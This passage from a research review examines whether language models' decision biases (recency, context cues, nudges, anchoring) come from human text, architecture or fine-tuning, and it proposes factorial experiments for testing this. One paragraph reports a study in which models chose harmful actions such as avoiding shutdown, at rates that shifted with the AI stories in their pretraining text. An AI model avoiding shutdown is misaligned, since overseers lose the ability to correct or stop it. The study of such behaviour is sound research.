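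Those choices differed sharply between people and models. After B lost 10 points, the models avoided it on the next trial, but one trial later they behaved almost as if the loss had never happened. People who had just chosen A were more likely to switch to B after B lost 10 points (58%) than after it gained 1 (48%). People were also least sensitive to a rare event three trials after it occurred, and became more sensitive later. Horowitz and Plonsky think this happens because people look for patterns in the sequence.

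They conclude that the models have a strong recency bias. A rule of picking whichever option paid more on the previous trial matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. In chat format, however, a rule of repeating a choice after a gain and otherwise switching fitted GPT-4o mini better, matching 88% of its choices, against 78% for the first rule.

Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that the recency comes from learning to predict text, in which case it would not be an inherited bias. They didn't test base models or other architectures, so this remains a guess.

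### Why a cue changes a purchase

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested a theory of how context affects shoppers. According to the theory, people first categorise a purchase as a treat or an errand, and the category changes how much weight they give to quality and price:

value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price).

Suppose a fancy jam has 3 more units of quality than a standard one and costs 2 more units. With a weight of 1 on quality and 2 on price, the fancy jam is worth 3 − 4 = −1 relative to the standard one, so the shopper buys the standard jam. If thinking of jam as a treat reverses the weights, the fancy jam is worth 6 − 2 = 4 more. A model could make the same switch by keeping the original weights and adding a bonus of 5 to the fancy jam. Varying the price and quality would show whether the model had changed the weights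 or added a bonus.

All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. The researchers could measure changes in the weights on price and quality for 50 combinations of ten models and five kinds of cue. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of them. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the figure would have been about 25%.

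A fixed bonus does not explain everything either, because the cues had more effect when the models were undecided. Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. That conclusion depends on how accurately the theory describes people, because they took their predictions from the theory and earlier human studies and did not give people the same questions.

### Stronger responses to nudges

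A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them. Cherep and colleagues also tested other nudges in the basket game where several models almost always accepted the default. When the game suggested one of six baskets at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the eight models took it 62% to 99% of the time. When the suggestion came after a choice, people followed it 34% of the time. Most models followed it more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini followed it 13% and 15% of the time.

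Following a nudge can be sensible. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and it raised GPT-4o mini's earnings from 143 to 180 points, slightly above people's 175. The early suggestions were for randomly chosen baskets. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned about as much as people (171 points), but with early ones it earned at least 12 points less.

The experiment's temperature setting of 0.2 may have exaggerated the difference between models and people, because it multiplies every difference between a model's scores by five. People took the default 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 2. A model that matched them at temperature 1 would have a log-odds of about 10 at temperature 0.2, and would take the default more than 99.9% of the time. Temperature made very little difference in Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks, but the basket game would have to be rerun at temperature 1 to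 find out whether it mattered there.

Cherep et al. (2026) report in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* that newer reasoning models sometimes respond to nudges about as much as people do, but they do so inconsistently and use a lot of computation. The earlier study also put records of human games in the prompt. Some models then gathered information more like people do, but they remained too sensitive to nudges. Cherep and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the models to go along with whatever a user seems to want. Testing the base models, which haven't had that training, on the same game would be a good way to check this.

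### When a match is evidence

Researchers who use models as substitutes for human participants face a similar problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for doing this validly. The first is that the model's training data must not contain the scenarios being tested, because otherwise a match between the model's responses and people's may not extend to new scenarios. A review of 53 studies comparing models with people found only one that had tested new scenarios.

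The second condition is that replacing people's answers with the model's does not change the quantity being estimated. Even small errors can violate this condition if they are related to what the experiment varies. Suppose people's average estimate is 40 after a low anchor and 44 after a high one, while the model's averages are 38 and 46. Each of the model's averages is off by only 2 points, and its average error is zero, but its anchoring effect is 8 points instead of 4.

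Models also show effects that people do not. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures held for one model, a significant result from that model would be no evidence that people show the effect. For the same reason, showing that a model has a well-known human bias is weak evidence that it copied the bias from people.

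### What each explanation predicts

Better evidence would come from experiments that change one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. "Tested" means an experiment on decision biases could have contradicted the prediction. "Partly" means the experiment used a different kind of task, changed more than one thing, or lacked a good human comparison.

| What changes | Learned from human text | Attention and context limits | Fine-tuning |
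|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus: biased choices rewritten | Bias weakens (untested) | No change (partly) | No change (untested) |
| Architecture, same corpus | No change (untested) | Order effects change (partly) | No change (untested) |
| Fine-tuning data | Bias stays with the base model (tested) | Bias stays with the base model (tested) | Bias follows the new data (tested) |
| Option order | Model favours the positions people favour (partly) | Favoured position depends on architecture and prompt length (partly) | Favoured position changes during fine-tuning (partly) |
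| Irrelevant text added | Little change (partly) | More errors and stronger order effects (partly) | No clear prediction |
| Familiar content replaced with invented content | Memorised results disappear, general habits remain (tested) | Order effects stay the same (untested) | Bias weakens if it came from similar examples (untested) |
| Strength of the human bias from item to item | Model's bias is stronger where people's is (untested) | No relation (untested) | Relation depends on the human answers used in tuning (untested) |

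Cross-tuning tested all three predictions about fine-tuning data, but it could not separate the explanations in the first two columns because they predict the same result. Separating them would require changing only the corpus or only the architecture, and most of the table's predictions for those changes are untested. Experiments on models trained from scratch on random lists cover part of the attention column, but those models recalled words rather than choosing products.

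The experiment in the last row needs no new training. Researchers could take 100 anchoring questions, measure how strongly each anchor pulls people and a model, and see whether the same questions produce strong anchoring in both. The comparison should control for how uncertain people and the model were without an anchor, because both may rely on an anchor more when they don't know the answer, and that alone could produce a correlation.

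Noise would also hide some of the relation. If the true correlation is *r*, the expected one is

observed correlation = r × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of model scores).

If the true correlation were 0.6 and the two sets of scores had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be only about 0.38. So a weak observed correlation would count against inheritance only if both sets of scores were reliable.

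### The missing experiment

The most informative experiment would be to train two architectures, each once on ordinary text and once on a copy in which biased choices have been rewritten, and then fine-tune each of the four base models in the same two ways. This factorial design includes every combination of architecture, training text and fine-tuning method.

To study anchoring, researchers would find passages in which someone hears an irrelevant number and then gives an estimate close to it, and would replace that estimate with one unrelated to the number. They would not change a buyer's response to an asking price, because the price gives information about the item's value. A language model would have to do the rewriting, and it could change the style or add biases of its own. The same model should therefore also rewrite the comparison text, leaving the biased choices in.

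Text rarely records position bias, so researchers could add examples to the training data instead of removing them. One set of stories could show people picking the first item for no reason, and another could show lists whose first item is the best. If only the second set made a model favour first items, the bias would not be inherited.

The second architecture should lack a causal mask over the prompt. It could process the prompt in both directions and then write its answer from left to right. Both architectures could then learn by predicting the next token, so a difference in training task would not explain the result.

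Suppose the four base models had these bias scores, which are invented:

| Architecture | Ordinary text | Rewritten text | Effect of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bidirectional | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Effect of the architecture | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

Rewriting the text lowers the score by 0.10 in both architectures, which is the corpus effect. Removing the causal mask lowers it by 0.25 with either text, which is the architecture effect. Both explanations would be partly right, and architecture would matter more for this bias. The remaining 0.05 would need another explanation, such as biased passages that the rewriting missed.

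### What an interaction would mean

The two effects simply add up in this example. Suppose instead that the bidirectional model scored 0.15 with both texts. Rewriting would then lower the score by 0.10 in the causal model and by nothing in the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is

interaction = (0.40 − 0.30) − (0.15 − 0.15) = 0.10.

If biased text increased the bias only in a model with a causal mask, there would be no single answer to what share of the bias came from the text.

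Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether the scale is absolute or proportional. In the original table, rewriting removes 0.10 from both scores, which is a quarter of the causal model's bias and two-thirds of the bidirectional model's. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

Adding two versions of fine-tuning would turn the four cells into eight. Both versions could use the same questions, one with example answers that contain the bias and the other with unbiased answers. If the biased examples added 0.20 to every score, the corpus effect would still be 0.10, and fine-tuning would have added a separate bias. If they doubled every score, the corpus effect would grow to 0.20, as expected if fine-tuning exposes a latent bias. Scores could also grow because the models answer more decisively, so the researchers should compare log-odds as well.

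An experiment on another behaviour suggests that such interactions occur. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in how their pretraining text described AI systems. The models then chose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. Adding stories about badly behaved AI raised the share of harmful choices from 45% to 51%. After identical fine-tuning, however, the model trained on these stories made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Each condition had only one training run, so the reversal could be due to chance.

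### Cost, seeds and model size

Tice and colleagues pretrained versions of one model, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues considered unrealistic. The strongest effect came from adding stories about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text. Harmful choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no stories. With one standard system prompt, the difference persisted after fine-tuning, with harmful choices at 34% without the added stories and 9% with them.

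This shows that a small change in the corpus can have a large and lasting effect on choices. But the stories described how AI systems behave, and the models answered as AI systems. Text about human shoppers may be less able to influence a model that is not answering as a human shopper.

Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor used for training AI. Training four base models once would take 80,000 hours, and training each three times would take 240,000, not including fine-tuning.

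Repeated runs are necessary because random seeds can change a bias score considerably. When Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo and T5 again on their original instruction data, the average scores over three seeds had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original fine-tuned models. Some of the mismatch may come from their cheaper training method. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each of the four cells has *n* runs, then

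standard error of the corpus effect = σ / √n

standard error of the interaction = 2σ / √n.

Three OLMo models had certainty-effect scores of −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, a standard deviation of about 0.16. With that much variation and three runs per cell, the estimated corpus effect would have a standard error of 0.09, so a true effect of 0.10 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Halving the error would take 12 runs per cell, and measuring the interaction as precisely as the corpus effect would take four times as many runs. Framing scores seem more stable, so framing may be the better bias to test first.

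Smaller models would make repeated runs practical, but their results may not apply to larger ones. A very small model may only guess, which would hide many biases. Biases also do not change consistently with size. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the largest Gemma 3 model responded to the cues about three times as strongly as the smallest, while the two larger Qwen 3 models responded less than the two smaller ones. Running the design at three sizes would show whether the corpus and architecture effects grow, shrink or stay the same as models get larger.

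### Cheaper substitutes

Existing models allow some of the architecture comparison. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) released pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair were trained on the same text, but one uses a causal mask and the other is bidirectional. Training each model on four H100s took from 6 days for the smallest to 40 days for the largest.

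Weller and colleagues used the pairs to study gender bias by having the models fill in missing pronouns. The bidirectional models chose neutral pronouns much more often, although both kinds favoured male pronouns over female ones. Models trained on the same text can therefore differ in bias. The attention mask may not be the cause, because the training tasks also differed: the causal models predicted the next token, while the bidirectional ones filled in blanks. The same method would work for a choice between two product cards, with "Left" or "Right" as the missing word.

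For the corpus comparison, researchers can repeat only part of a model's pretraining. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the model family of that name, repeated segments of pretraining with the gender of pronouns swapped. *Rewriting History* (2025) did something similar with newer models, swapping pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions, and this reduced gender bias at both model sizes tested. The same procedure could be used for biased choices, although they are much harder to find and change than pronouns.

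Tice and colleagues also found that changing the text late in base training can be enough to affect the model's choices. After fine-tuning, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time when the stories about well-behaved AI were added only in the last 1% of base training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

Researchers could combine these methods using the models of Weller and colleagues, who released more than 200 intermediate versions along with the training text in the order it was used. For all but the largest models, the last training stage used about 50 billion of roughly 2 trillion tokens. Repeating that stage with ordinary and rewritten text would fill the first four cells using about 2.5% of the compute needed for full training. That stage also includes some instruction data, which researchers would need to remove or keep identical across runs.

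If the bias fell, that would show that the text can change it. If it did not, the text could still be the cause, because the model would already have learned from almost 2 trillion tokens of unrewritten text.
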